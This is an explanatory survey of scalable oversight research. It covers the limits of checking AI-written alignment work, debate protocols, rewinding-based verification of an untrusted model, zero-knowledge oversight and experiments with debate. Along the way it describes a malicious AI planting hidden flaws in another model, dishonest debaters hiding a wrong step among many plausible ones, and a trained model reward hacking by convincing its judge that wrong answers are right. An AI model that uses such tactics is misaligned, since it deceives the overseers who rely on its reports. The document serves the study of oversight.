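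Someone who accepts all this can still hold that evaluation is easier than generation. A buyer who misses flaws in a fridge would probably do even worse at building one.

A checking loop, however, needs evaluation to catch errors reliably, and taking less work doesn't guarantee that. A reviewer who reads a paper in three hours and misses half of the serious errors works much faster than its authors did, but is still an unreliable verifier. So Leike can be right that checking takes less work even if Wentworth is also right that it misses too much.

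Selecting the answers that look best makes this worse. One comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that choosing research because it looks promising to human reviewers also favours research that fools them. A reply says it is unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research. Leike accepts that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss the flaw.

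Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written alignment research could mislead people even if no system tries to deceive them. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people are worst at noticing. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten assume that the system can't tell a test from real use, and this assumption has a 5% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the mistake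 may come to light only after someone has released a dangerous system.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports in the later post *Alignment is not solved* little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, although the team's research on overseeing capable systems had focused on them for much of 2025. Leike remains optimistic because researchers can measure progress in many other areas of alignment, and also argues that people only need to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they could still read and understand. A commenter objects that every long task includes many small judgements, such as which patterns in the data to report, and that closely related models would get the same ones wrong.

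In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, then using the results to help with more conceptual research. There is some evidence for the first step. Anthropic reports that AI agents found training methods that improved models' scores on safety benchmarks without making the models less capable, and that these methods did better than experienced researchers' ideas. The best method also held up in a separate test of the model's behaviour over longer conversations. But the benchmarks and the separate test are only proxies for how the model will behave in real use.

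### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, a person or an AI model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems.

Debate can make a universal claim easier to check. If one model claims that every clause of a contract is sound, its opponent can point to a bad clause, and the judge only has to read that one. If a report on a medicine leaves out liver damage, the opponent can point that out.

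Some disputes take several rounds. Suppose one model reports the total of a million numbers and a challenger says it is wrong. The model must then give a separate total for each half of the list. If these add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, and the challenger picks that half for the next round. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

If both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs with a single prover achieve the same. Chen and colleagues explain that the result for debate, unlike that for interactive proofs, still holds when the computation consults an outside source such as human judgement.

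No real model has unlimited computing power, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed "doubly-efficient" debate in 2023. They consider computations in which some steps are human judgements. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, and a dishonest one gains nothing from doing exponentially more. The judge needs only a few human judgements.

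The result assumes one debater argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues add that using debate for safety also requires the debaters to be equally capable and to have an incentive to contradict each other. This incentive works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true for every task. A dishonest debater could present an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and newer versions of debate try to reduce it.

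The theory also treats every human judgement as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes in exchanges with a single model. Its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and users have to supply both rates.

### Overseeing a single model

If both debaters are untrustworthy, debate offers no protection. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model and doesn't assume that it is honest. The method relies on the operator being able to save the model's state and restore it later.

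Suppose a task involves a million human judgements, and a model predicts them all and derives a result from them. Guan and colleagues assume, as Chen and colleagues did, that the task is robust, meaning for example that changing 1% of the judgements would not change the result. A wrong result can then follow only if more than 1% of the predictions are wrong. In that case, a person who checks 300 of them at random will find a wrong one with probability 95%.

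This works only if the model's answer to one question can't depend on the others. The verifier saves the model's state after the model has fixed its list, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about the next. The verifier must also confirm that the claimed result follows from the list, which it can do without reading all of it.

Guan and colleagues prove that a dishonest model then succeeds with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the procedure makes that probability as small as the user likes. The guarantee fails if the task isn't robust, or if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

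In a test, a small program for recognising handwritten digits replaced the human. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, even for a computation with 67 million such steps, and the chance of missing a wrong result was below one in a trillion. With simple random sampling, 76 questions would be enough only if a wrong result required about 30% of the answers to be wrong, which is probably true of few real tasks.

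Sometimes the person checking an answer isn't allowed to see the data behind it. An employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to the worker's medical records. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a model can prove such a conclusion without revealing anything else. They show that this is impossible in general when the conclusion depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, and that debate doesn't help.

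Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, invent perfect results for it, and otherwise behave like an honest company. A partner can expose this only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any check that reliably catches dishonest companies also reveals the structure of an honest company's molecule.

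The problem goes away if the doctor or laboratory digitally signs every answer. A model can then prove that it holds genuine signed answers and that its conclusion follows from them, without revealing the answers. The proof relies on the security of certain standard cryptographic functions, but it does not require an honest opponent or a robust task. The user still has to trust the doctor's judgement, because a signature only certifies that the doctor gave the answer.

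### What experiments with debate have found

In the earliest experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Later experiments had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate often did no better than letting the judge answer alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers picked topics on which about half the participants would start with the wrong belief.

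Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve in consultancy, where one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. The debate percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, but coin tosses could plausibly get 53 out of 92 right. If a verifier is right 57.6% of the time on both true and false statements, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a statement is true by only about 1.4. Weighted voting among several judges did better, at 65.3%.

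AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by reducing f by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

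Very weak judges may do better when two models work through their disagreement together than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that, in one test, this approach produced a gain of 6.3% over debate for the weakest judge, but losses of 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. Models that share an error can also agree on a wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to alert the judge.

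The strongest evidence for debate comes from using it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to convince the judge that wrong solutions were right, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read each critique before deciding. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

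Debate raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with the correct answers. The method needed a 150-word limit on each critique. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could see when the model trained without debate began to get worse. Developers who train a model to write research reports have no correct answers to compare against, so they may not notice when it starts to fool the judge.
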